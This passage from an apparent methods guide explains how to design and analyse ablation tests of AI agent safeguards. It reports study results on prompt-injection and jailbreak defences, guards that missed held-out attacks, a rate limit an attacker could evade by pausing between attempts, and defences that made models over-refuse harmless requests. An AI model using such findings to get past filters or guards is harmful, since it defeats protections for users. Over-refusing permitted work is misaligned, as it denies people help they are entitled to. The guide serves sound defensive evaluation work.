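| Graph | 44.9% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% |
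| Retrieval and graph | 84.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Retrieval and generation | 19.4% | 0% | 76.9% |
| Graph and generation | 6.9% | 4.6% | 68.5% |
| All three | 16.7% | 0% | 79.6% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the retrieval layer raised accuracy under poisoning by 0.435 on its own but by only 0.148 when the generation layer was also on, an interaction of −0.287. The generation layer refused most questions, including many that the system could have answered correctly once the retrieval layer had removed the false text. The smaller gain therefore reflects more than overlap in the attacks the two layers stop.

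With all three layers on, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only one question in six correctly. The retrieval layer alone is a much better choice, at least where someone can keep the list of approved documents accurate. We can't tell from the attack success rates whether the retrieval and generation layers overlap. Adding their individual effects predicts an impossible attack success rate of −8.8%. If the two layers worked independently, the rate would be about 0.7%, or one or two successes in 216 answers, which is too close to the observed zero to distinguish.

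The retrieval layer's Shapley value of 0.268 is a fair average of its effect, but the effect ranged from 0.097 to 0.435 depending on which other layers were on. A team choosing a configuration should therefore look at the results of the individual arms.

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, also tested every combination of three layers. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that the model answers using documents the system has looked up.) The first layer screens the user's input, the second marks retrieved text as less trusted than the operator's instructions, and the third checks the output. Without them, 71.4% of attacks succeeded. The forecast below treats the layers as independent filters:

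| Layers on | Attack success | Forecast | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| Context | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Input and context | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

The full framework removed 60.1 percentage points, while the single effects sum to 79.6, so the abstract's claim that the combined effect "exceeds the sum of individual contributions" is false in percentage points. The claim does hold when the comparison is with independent filters, because 11.3% is lower than the 17.3% expected from them. The results for pairs of layers suggest that the gain comes mainly from combining the context and output layers.

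The false alarms are harder to explain. Adding the context layer to the output layer alone raised them from 6.7% to 7.4%, yet Ahmed and colleagues say the full framework has fewer (4.8%) than some pairs because the context layer stops injections before they reach the output layer. The input layer affected 5.1% of harmless queries by itself and sees each query first, so the full framework should affect at least as many unless that layer behaves differently when the others are on. With only 224 harmless queries in the test, the difference between 7.4% and 4.8% is about six queries and could be chance.

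### When the full set contains something extra

To measure how safeguards interact, a study needs a combined arm that contains exactly the safeguards in the single arms. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested simple stand-ins for chatbot services against five categories of threat from a list published by OWASP, a security organisation. The test found 40 vulnerabilities with no defences, 25 with a filter for known attack phrases, 6 with limits on usage, and 0 in the full arm, which had both. But the full arm also had a login requirement for the list of tools and a scrubber that removes personal data and passwords, so its result doesn't isolate the interaction between the filter and the limits.

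Applying the interaction formula to those totals gives +9, but this doesn't measure the interaction because the last arm also has two new controls. All six vulnerabilities that remained under the usage limits involved access to tools, which the login requirement was designed to prevent. Maiorano acknowledges that the design can't separate interactions from independent effects. A fifth arm with only the phrase filter and the usage limits would have been enough to measure their interaction.

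Even runs with a single safeguard can make two safeguards look redundant when they aren't. The phrase filter and the usage limits each removed all 12 jailbreak vulnerabilities (successful attempts to talk the service out of its rules), but the usage limits did so only because the tester sent requests so quickly that the service began rejecting all of them. In a separate, slower test, the usage limits blocked none of the attack prompts. With both safeguards on, an attacker who waited a few seconds between attempts would face only the phrase filter.

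### Running half of the combinations

With four safeguards, each either on or off, a full factorial needs 16 arms. A half-size factorial uses eight, chosen so that each safeguard is on in four arms and off in four, and each on/off combination of any two safeguards appears in two arms.

A half-fraction design for four factors codes each factor as −1 when it is off and +1 when it is on. It includes all eight combinations of A, B and C, and sets the fourth factor, D, to the product of the other three (D = ABC). D is then on when exactly one or all three of the others are on, so every arm has zero, two or four factors on.

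The cost is that some effects become impossible to tell apart:

- The average effect of each factor is mixed with the interaction among the other three, so A is mixed with BCD, and D with ABC.
- The interactions between pairs are mixed with each other: AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC.

Statisticians call this a Resolution IV design. The estimate of each factor's average effect isn't mixed with the interaction between any two factors, so it is reliable if interactions among three factors are small.

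Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used this design to test four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for a simulator. The aids were a search tool (R), a check that runs when the agent tries to finish (S), a validator the agent can call while working (X) and a sheet of notes (M). The score measures similarity to a correct file, from 0 to 1:

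| Aids on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.910 |
| R and M | 0.885 |
| S and M | 0.919 |
| R and S | 0.857 |
| X and M | 0.921 |
| R and X | 0.893 |
| S and X | 0.917 |
| All four | 0.885 |

The four arms with R average 0.880 and the four without it average 0.917, so R's average effect is −0.037. The other three effects are all within about 0.011 of zero. The design therefore identified one aid, R, that probably does harm.

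It can't identify the interactions, though. The estimated interaction between R and S is about −0.02, and the estimate for X and M is identical because both calculations add and subtract the same eight scores in the same way. If the effect is real, only more arms can show which pair causes it.

Ho and colleagues ran one more arm, with S, X and M on, which they describe as the best combination predicted by the average effects. But those effects predict that X and M without S would do slightly better, and that arm was already in the design. The extra arm is still useful for checking predictions made by adding up the average effects. The prediction for this arm was 0.923 and it scored 0.911, a difference well within the variation between runs.

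On a harder set of tasks, three combinations of aids raised the score from 0.720 without aids to between 0.768 and 0.783. All three included X, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each aid.

This design is riskier for safeguards because interactions among three of them may be large. Suppose three filters work independently and each halves the attack success rate. A 40% rate then falls to 20% with one filter, 10% with two and 5% with three. Measured in percentage points, these rates show a three-way interaction of 5 points, even though the filters are independent. Analysing the logarithm of the rate removes the interaction for independent filters, but the logarithm is undefined for an arm in which no attack succeeds.

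Liu offers some evidence that a model without interactions can be enough. In one test, such a model explained about 92% of the variation among the 32 arms. Most of that variation came from whether the agent had tools at all, though, so the figure doesn't show that interactions among the other parts were small.

### What a full factorial can reveal

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, ran all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The tools were a specialised translation model, a search for existing definitions and feedback from the Lean compiler. These are the shares of 400 statements that compiled and that two judge models both rated faithful:

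| | Neither other tool | Translator | Search | Translator and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compiler feedback | 19.75% | 24.50% | 33.00% | 36.00% |
| Compiler feedback | 61.25% | 58.75% | 62.00% | 60.50% |

Averaged over the arms with and without the translator, search added 12.4 points without compiler feedback and 1.2 with it, an interaction of −11.1. This is probably because the agent can also learn from the compiler's error messages which definitions exist. In a leave-one-out study, search would have added 1.75 points, and researchers might have dismissed it. In a study of each tool alone, it would have added 13.25.

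The arm with no tools is an imperfect baseline because Zhang and colleagues used a single answer from the model instead of an agent that could take several steps. The 13.25 points therefore include any benefit of working in steps. But with the translator on, both arms of each comparison use the full agent, and search still added 11.5 points without feedback and 1.75 with it, so the interaction between search and feedback doesn't depend on that baseline.

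Adding search to compiler feedback also cut the number of compiler runs by 30%, a benefit that the accuracy figures don't show, though the agent made more than 1,700 searches. Whether two tools are redundant can therefore depend on the metric as well as the scale.

### Choosing a design under a fixed budget

Suppose the shop has four safeguards and can run 1,600 episodes. It could run a leave-one-out study with 320 episodes in each of five arms, or a full factorial with 100 in each of sixteen. In the factorial, every episode helps estimate every safeguard's average effect, because 800 episodes have the safeguard and 800 don't. But for comparing the full set with the set missing one safeguard, the factorial has only 100 episodes on each side, while leave-one-out has 320.

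A half-size factorial with 200 episodes per arm also compares 800 episodes with 800, so it estimates average effects no more precisely than the full one. It saves money only when each arm adds its own cost, such as training employees to approve actions, or when every arm must run a whole benchmark. With D = ABC, every arm has zero, two or four safeguards, so the shop could not directly measure the effect of adding the first safeguard or dropping one from the full set.

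The team should therefore start from the decision it has to make:

| Situation | Arms to run |
|---|---|
| Whether to drop one safeguard from a finished product | The full set and the full set without it, with most of the episodes |
| Two or three safeguards, any combination possible | All four or eight combinations |
| Four safeguards, and switching them costs almost nothing | All sixteen combinations |
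| Four safeguards, and each arm is expensive to set up | A half-size factorial to find the large effects, then the arms needed for the decision |
| Five or more safeguards | No safeguards, the full set and each leave-one-out arm, then all four combinations of any pair that may overlap |

When testing a pair in the last case, the team should keep the other safeguards as it would ship them. It should never drop two safeguards because each looked unnecessary on its own, unless it has tested the agent with both removed.

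Finally, the team should save some of the budget to rerun the winning combination, because the top score among many combinations is often partly due to luck. In Liu's first run on the question-answering test, tools alone beat the full set of five parts by 0.074. Over ten runs, the gap shrank to 0.056, and tools alone were no longer clearly better than tools with memory.

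## Choosing models, tasks and scoring rules

A comparison between two arms measures a safeguard's effect for the models, tasks and scoring rule used. Changing any of these can hide the effect, exaggerate it or reverse it. Which of these a team should hold fixed and which it should vary depends on whether it wants to learn about one product or about agents in general.

### The agent's model and the safeguard's model

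Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, tested teams of agents running a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sent them messages. An attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function, so the score came from the state of the simulator and not from what the agents said. One agent was a safety adviser that could report concerns but not veto actions. The ablation compared teams with and without the adviser, using two models, in normal operation and during an accident, with ten optional guardrails all on or all off. Attack success, from about 72 sessions per arm, was:

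| Condition | GPT-5.4 mini, without / with adviser | Effect | Claude Haiku 4.5, without / with adviser | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, guardrails off | 26.4% / 18.1% | −8.3 | 38.2% / 33.3% | −4.9 |
| Normal operation, guardrails on | 20.8% / 1.4% | −19.4 | 33.3% / 43.1% | +9.8 |
| Accident, guardrails off | 23.6% / 40.3% | +16.7 | 40.8% / 33.3% | −7.5 |
| Accident, guardrails on | 29.2% / 29.2% | 0 | 44.4% / 33.3% | −11.1 |

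Lee and colleagues emphasise normal operation with guardrails on, where the adviser cut attack success by 19.4 points with GPT and raised it by 9.8 points with Claude. In the logs, the adviser running on Claude approved many requests that the one running on GPT rejected. But in an accident with the guardrails off, the adviser raised attack success with GPT and lowered it with Claude. Averaged over all four conditions, it lowered attack success by about 3 points with each model.

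The adviser's effect varied greatly between conditions, and some of that variation is probably chance. The 9.8-point rise is only seven more successful attacks in 72 sessions. Lee and colleagues ran each model with a single random seed and say that the largest differences need confirming with more seeds. The attacker also wrote new messages for each model, so one model may have faced harder attacks than the other. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the adviser works with GPT and backfires with Claude.

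The adviser always ran on the same model as the rest of the team, so changing the model also changed the safeguard. If the shop wants to know whether its reviewer's effect depends on the agent's model or the reviewer's own, it has to vary the two separately. Two models give four pairings of agent and reviewer, each tested with the reviewer on and off.

Some safeguards have more consistent effects. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared checks on an agent's tool calls with safety instructions in its prompt. The checks mainly catch the agent's own mistakes, such as a missing argument or a skipped step. They did better than the instructions with all six models tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. A team that relied on the result for one model could still misjudge the size of the improvement for another by a factor of almost three.

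A team choosing a safeguard for its own product should test it on the exact model it will ship, and retest whenever the model changes. To support a general claim, a team needs to test several models, preferably from different developers, and should report the results for each model before averaging them.

### Ceilings and floors

A safeguard can't reduce attack success that is already zero. This floor effect can make a useful safeguard look worthless. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), a study of filters for teams of agents, a filter on shared memory blocked one kind of attack in 20 runs with GPT-5 and 11 with Qwen, but in none with Llama. Llama itself rejected the attacks, so none succeeded. An ablation on Llama alone would have found no effect and could not have shown whether the filter works.

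A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. If the shop's agent already completes every ordinary task in the test, no safeguard can raise benign utility. Very easy tasks can also hide a loss. If every request takes only one step, for example, the conversation never grows long enough for the reviewer's comments to push out the customer's first message.

A pilot run of the unprotected agent shows which tasks leave room for a safeguard to change the result. But selecting tasks by their pilot results can create a false effect. Suppose 100 attacks each have a 50% chance of succeeding, and the shop keeps the 50 that happened to succeed in the pilot. If it runs those 50 again with a safeguard that does nothing, about 25 will succeed, so attack success will appear to have fallen from 100% to about 50%. The shop can avoid this error by running the selected tasks again both with and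 without the safeguard.

A set of attacks that often work is good for detecting whether a safeguard has any effect, but it overstates how many attacks the safeguard would stop in ordinary use, where many would fail even without it.

### Benign tasks that resemble attacks

Measuring over-refusal requires some harmless tasks that share features with attacks. At the shop, a customer might write "please ignore my last email and send the refund to my new card", or a return form might quote a scam message that the customer received. An input filter that reacts to certain phrases will block both, and the shop won't find out if it tests only questions about parcels.

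*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that very cautious defences in which a model checks itself often made it refuse more benign requests, while rule-based defences best preserved performance. The paper studied jailbreak defences for language models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to agents that use tools.

Harmless look-alikes are much more common in such a test than in real use, so experimenters should report results on them separately from results on ordinary tasks. If a filter blocks 20% of look-alikes, and look-alikes are 1% of the shop's requests, those blocks affect only 0.2% of all requests.

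### Attacks that the developers have not seen

People who tune a safeguard usually look at the attacks it misses and change it until it stops them. Its score on those attacks is then weak evidence of how well it stops new ones. A held-out set of attacks, which the people tuning the safeguard never see, tests whether it also stops attacks it wasn't tuned on.

In *Who Guards the Guard?*, Quincozes, Souza and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on guards that inspect what passes between an agent and its tools. They compared fixed rules, a language model guard, and a hybrid that applied the rules first and then used a router to call the language model only when the content matched certain patterns.

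The development set contained 19 attacks. The researchers ran each attack twice with each of six guard models, for 228 runs per condition. They then froze the code and prompts and wrote 42 new attacks and 20 harmless look-alikes. For the new set, they averaged the runs of each case before averaging across cases, so that repeating a case did not give it extra weight.

| Condition | Attack success, development | Attack success, held-out | Harmless held-out tasks preserved |
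|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.47% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 15.79% | 54.76% | 100% |
| Language model guard | 53.07% | 50.60% | 92.08% |
| Hybrid | 0% | 54.76% | 100% |

The hybrid went from stopping every attack to stopping fewer than half. According to the logs, the router never called the language model in 744 held-out runs, so the hybrid behaved exactly like the fixed rules and missed the same 23 attacks.

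The 228 runs made the development result look much stronger than it was. Since the fixed rules give the same answer every time, their 36 failures came from three attacks, each run 12 times. The hybrid's whole advantage over the rules therefore came from three attacks that its developers had already seen. More repetitions of the same 19 attacks would not have exposed the problem, because the router's patterns covered those attacks and few others. The new attacks were only new variants of the 14 types that the benchmark already covered.

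The language model guard seems to have held up better than the fixed rules. The difference looks larger in the table than it is, because the main held-out analysis left out two guard models that did badly in development. For the four guard models in both tests, attack success rose from about 41% to 51%, still much less than the 39-point rise for the fixed rules.

On the held-out set, the two GPT-OSS guard models each preserved all 60 harmless runs, while the two Llama guard models preserved 48 and 53. But the Llama models let through only about 40% of attacks, compared with about 60% for the GPT-OSS models. The development set had just four harmless cases, so the team had little chance of seeing this trade-off there.

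The same researchers wrote both sets of attacks, and the tasks covered only file reading, web addresses and tables, so 54.76% is not an estimate for real products. The drop from development to held-out attacks is the more useful result. A team that repairs its router after reading the 23 failures will need another held-out set, because those 42 attacks have become development data. Any held-out set is also fixed in advance, so it can overstate protection against an attacker who knows about the safeguard.

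### How a harness can change the test

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested whether safety scores for a bare model still hold when a harness surrounds it. Six models answered the same questions in four configurations:

- In the direct configuration, the model received the question and answered it.
- In ReAct, it could reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
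- In the critic configuration, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer, and the first could then revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and combined the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks that measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user to please them) and whether the model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The study collected 62,808 responses and kept 60,112 after exclusions. The largest exclusion was 2,000 responses that a provider had generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, which shows why experimenters should log which model produced each response.

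| Configuration | Safe answers, all benchmarks | Difference from direct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

The two small losses lay within the registered margin of 2 points, so these harnesses made almost no difference on average, but an average can hide large changes. In the bias benchmark, some questions come with a passage that contains the answer. Others have a passage that doesn't, and the right answer is "unknown". The critic raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but cut it on the answerable ones from 84.9% to 67.9%. A test with only unanswerable questions would have made the critic look like an improvement. The critic resembles the shop's reviewer, and the answerable questions serve the same purpose as harmless tasks that resemble attacks.

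Scores also moved in opposite directions for different models on identical questions. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average change across the five models with valid data was only +0.4 points. Llama had far more room to improve than to get worse, which may explain part of the difference, but Opus had room to move either way.

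Much of the map-reduce loss came from a fault in how the harness passed on the question. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the answer options were usually left out when the model split a question into parts. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 original inputs contained markers for answer options, but at most five inputs at any later step did. At the final step, the model received the options again and had to match them to partial answers written without them.

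Gringras tested this explanation by adding the options back at every step, using 200 questions on bias and truthfulness:

| Model | Correct, direct | Correct, map-reduce | Correct, map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

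Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss across the five models, but nearly all of it for Opus and none for Llama. The repaired version also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery. Even so, much of the 7.3-point drop came from missing text, and a team that saw only the drop could easily have concluded that splitting up tasks weakens a model's values.

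The study reports that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of harness only 0.5%. Harnesses may still matter for individual models, because opposite effects on different models cancel out in the 0.5% figure. The study scored answers to questions rather than actions by working agents, so its percentages don't predict how often an agent would break a rule.

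### Scoring rules that create or reverse an effect

A scorer that makes mistakes doesn't necessarily bias a comparison. Let *r* be the true violation rate in an arm, *s* the share of violations that the scorer catches and *f* the share of clean episodes that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is:

*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)

If a scorer catches a fraction *s* of violations and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of clean episodes, and both rates are the same in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, a 20-point effect would shrink to 17 points, but the scorer's errors wouldn't create an effect where none exists.

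A scorer can bias the comparison if its mistakes differ between arms. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 20% of episodes with or without the shop's reviewer, but the reviewer adds reassuring comments to the conversation that lead a model judge to miss more violations. If the judge catches 90% of violations without the reviewer and 60% with it, the measured rates are 18% and 12%, and the reviewer appears to prevent a third of violations.

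An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* detected refusals by searching for keywords, although its registered plan called for a model judge. Harnesses make models write longer answers with more visible reasoning, which the keyword rule tended to misclassify as partial compliance. The two scorers agreed only weakly, and only one of five exploratory findings stayed about the same when the judge replaced the keyword rule. A 14.2-point fall on one measure for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise, a 28.6-point fall in an agreement measure disappeared, and an apparent leakage rate of 39.3% dropped to 4.4%.

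The answer format mattered too. On matched questions about sycophancy, models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 on the open-ended ones. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judge scored the open-ended ones, so the gap may come from the scoring as well as the format.

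Experimenters also need a rule for scoring runs that crash or produce an unreadable answer. In Gringras's results, ReAct lowered Gemini's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 1.6 points when unreadable answers were counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded. Counting them as failures makes sense for a product, since the customer gets nothing usable, while excluding them gives a better measure of the answers the model did give. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records whether a run ended properly separately from whether it solved the task, and finds that the best harness for a given model could differ between the two measures.

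A scorer should not use the same rules as the safeguard it evaluates. If the shop's filter and its scoring program search for the same suspicious phrases, the scorer will miss every attack that the filter misses. Quincozes and colleagues avoided this by scoring with a separate program that searched for unique markers planted in the data instead of using the guard's detection patterns.

### Checking a model judge

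The most direct way to check a model judge is to have people score a sample of the same episodes. Naik and colleagues did this for 60 cases, and their judge agreed with the people on 56. This is encouraging, but 60 cases are too few to show whether the judge's mistakes differ by model or safeguard. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had also generated the test scenarios, so if it misunderstood what a correct answer was, the error could affect both the task and the score.

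A second model can check many more cases, although two models may share the same mistakes. Gringras had Opus 4.6 rescore part of the refusal benchmark, and it agreed with the main judge on 94.7% of 3,451 rows. In a smaller check across all four benchmarks, GPT-5.2 agreed with the original scores on 90% of answers. Cohen's kappa (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.79 overall but 0.49 on the refusal benchmark, the only one that needed a judge. The high overall figure came mostly from questions with a fixed answer key. Studies should therefore report agreement for each metric and arm, and reserve most human checking for cases that require judgement.

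Blind scoring keeps the judge from knowing which arm an episode came from. Gringras gave responses random identifiers and removed traces of the harness and the model before the judge saw them. The shop would likewise remove the reviewer's name and comments from its records, but it must keep evidence of what happened, such as the list of payments. Some differences in style may still reveal the arm.

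Reading raw outputs beside their scores catches errors that agreement figures can miss. While testing commercial harnesses, Gringras found a 48-point gap that came entirely from a bug in the program that extracted answers. A missing formatting step had also produced an apparent score of 0%.

### A procedure for selecting conditions

1. Start with the model version, settings and harness that the product will use. Add other models only if the claim is meant to cover them, and keep the safeguard's own model fixed while changing the agent's.
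2. Run the unprotected agent on a pilot set to find tasks where the result can move in either direction. After selecting tasks, run every arm again.
3. Include ordinary tasks, attacks and harmless tasks that resemble attacks, and report each group separately.
4. Ask someone who doesn't tune the safeguard to write the held-out tasks. Freeze the safeguard before running them.
5. Write the scoring rule, including what happens to crashed and unreadable runs. Try it on pilot outputs from every arm and read a sample by hand.
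6. Hide the arm from the judge, and compare its scores with human scores in each arm.
7. Log what the model received and every time the safeguard ran. If the safeguard never ran on the held-out tasks, find out why before interpreting its effect.

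## How many tasks and repeated runs are needed

An agent that breaks a rule in 20% of episodes will rarely do so in exactly 20 out of 100. The count depends partly on which tasks the team happened to choose (task noise) and partly on how the agent's behavior varies between attempts at the same task (run noise). Adding tasks reduces both kinds of noise, but repeating the same tasks reduces only run noise.

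### Task noise and run noise

If a team runs *n* tasks *T* times each and averages the outcomes, the variance of the average is:

*V*_task/*n* + *V*_run/(*nT*)

*V*_task measures how much the agent's true violation rate differs between tasks, and *V*_run measures how much its outcome varies between runs of the same task. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

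Two hypothetical agents each have a 20% violation rate. The first always breaks a rule on a fifth of tasks and never on the rest, so repeating a task adds no information. The second has a 20% chance of breaking a rule on every task, so repeating a task adds as much information as running a new one. The intraclass correlation, *V*_task/(*V*_task + *V*_run), measures where an agent falls between these extremes. It is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

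If an agent has a 20% violation rate and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, 400 episodes give these standard errors:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.2 points |
| 25 | 16 | 5.8 points |

For a fixed number of episodes, adding more tasks is always at least as good as adding more runs per task. Repeats make sense when the team has run out of tasks, or when adding a new task takes much more work than rerunning an existing one.

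In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the intraclass correlation of agents' results on two sets of questions, usually running each question 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's hardest questions, where about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question.

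The study also recommends trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. This is a bad rule for judging a safeguard. If an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on every task, the intraclass correlation stays at zero even though the improvement is real.

### A paired comparison on 200 tasks

Suppose the shop runs each of 200 different tasks once without a safeguard and once with it, and violations fall from 30 to 20. All figures are invented.

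| | No violation with safeguard | Violation with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No violation without safeguard | 165 | 5 |
| Violation without safeguard | 15 | 15 |

With the safeguard, 15 tasks no longer had violations and five had new ones. The exact McNemar test uses only these 20 changed tasks. If the safeguard had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would be about 0.04.

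Treating the arms as two unrelated groups of 200 tasks would give a p-value of about 0.13. That test allows for one arm getting easier tasks by chance, which can't happen here because both arms had the same tasks.

The totals alone aren't enough to do the paired test. If the safeguard had removed ten violations and created none, the totals would still be 30 and 20, but the p-value would be 0.002. If it had removed 20 and created ten, the p-value would be about 0.10. A study should therefore report how many tasks changed in each direction.

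When each task has several runs per arm, the team can average them and compare the averages task by task. The variance of the measured effect is then:

*V*_effect/*n* + (*V*_run,A + *V*_run,B)/(*nT*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this formula to plan sample sizes when both arms have the same number of runs. *V*_effect measures how much the safeguard's true effect differs between tasks. A task's difficulty does not add to *V*_effect if it is the same in both arms.

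Pairing removes much of the task noise but none of the run noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that run noise usually made up most of the noise left after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with about 50% accuracy would need to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduced the required difference to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

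Wang's data covers only tests that check whether answers are correct. A safeguard that always fixes one kind of task and always ruins another would have a large *V*_effect, and repeated runs would help less. For example, the shop's permission check stops an improper $180 refund but also blocks a proper refund to a replacement card.

### Detecting a gain of one or two points

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs by running coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times under each of 12 configurations. An agent's best and worst passes through the tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

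These figures show how many passes a team needs. If *s* is the standard deviation between passes and each arm gets *n* passes, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). To reach p < 0.05, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Solving for *n* gives:

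*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*s*²/*d*²

With *s* at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain requires 2 × 7.84 × 2.25/4 = 8.8 passes per arm, which rounds up to 9. Detecting a gain half that size requires four times as many passes, 35.3, which rounds up to 36. With 500 tasks and two arms, the study would take 9,000 episodes for the 2-point gain and 36,000 for the 1-point gain.

A smaller benchmark doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed. On 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be √5 times larger, so detecting a 2-point gain would take 45 passes per arm, or about the same 4,500 episodes. The formula accounts only for run noise, so nine passes can show that one arm is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on 500 others.

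Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at that setting. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the agent being tested. Lowering the temperature can also make an uncertain answer always right or always wrong, which turns run noise into task noise that repeated runs can't reduce.

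### Measuring the noise floor

A team should run the same arm twice and count how many task outcomes change before crediting a safeguard with any changes. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* for seven models in three coding harnesses. On 45 difficult tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed a median of 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

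They also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on a larger set of about 445 tasks. In the first run, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, one was a statistically significant 3.4 points behind another. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. The second run alone would have suggested an effect that the two runs together don't support.

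The 45-task set was also too small for most comparisons. If fewer than six tasks change outcome, an exact McNemar test can't reach p < 0.05, even if every change goes the same way. At the rate of change that Liu and Han observed, 45 tasks were too few to detect a difference of any size with 80% power. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points.

The noise can be just as large on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 AUC, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs each, the weaker one came out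 ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Distinguishing the best agent from the worst would have taken about 39 runs per agent with one model and 113 with another.

A rerun also provides the run variance, *V*_run, for planning a study. For outcomes scored as yes or no, the expected share of tasks that change between two identical runs is twice *V*_run, so a 10% rate of change means a *V*_run of about 0.05. Wang warns against estimating *V*_run from the spread of a few total scores. In an example with 100 tasks and five runs, that method has a typical error of about 70%, compared with about 3% when using individual task results.

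### Why interactions need more data

Suppose a study runs all four combinations of two safeguards, each arm's measured violation rate has variance *v*, and the errors are independent. A safeguard's average effect is the average rate of the two arms with it minus the average rate of the two without it, so its variance is *v*. The interaction adds two of the rates and subtracts the other two, without averaging, so its variance is 4*v*.

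The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many episodes. Detecting one half that size takes 16 times as many.

In the flight-delay study, switching to a larger model improved the score by an average of 0.0091 across three agents, with a standard error of about 0.0013. The difference between two agents' improvements had a standard error of about 0.003, more than twice as large, partly because each comparison used only two of the three agents. A study large enough to show that a safeguard works may therefore be far too small to show whether it works less well alongside another safeguard. If such a study finds no interaction, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

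### When no violations occur

Suppose an agent commits no violations in 100 independent trials with a safeguard on. If the true violation rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^100. That probability equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

If no violations occur, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a violation, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

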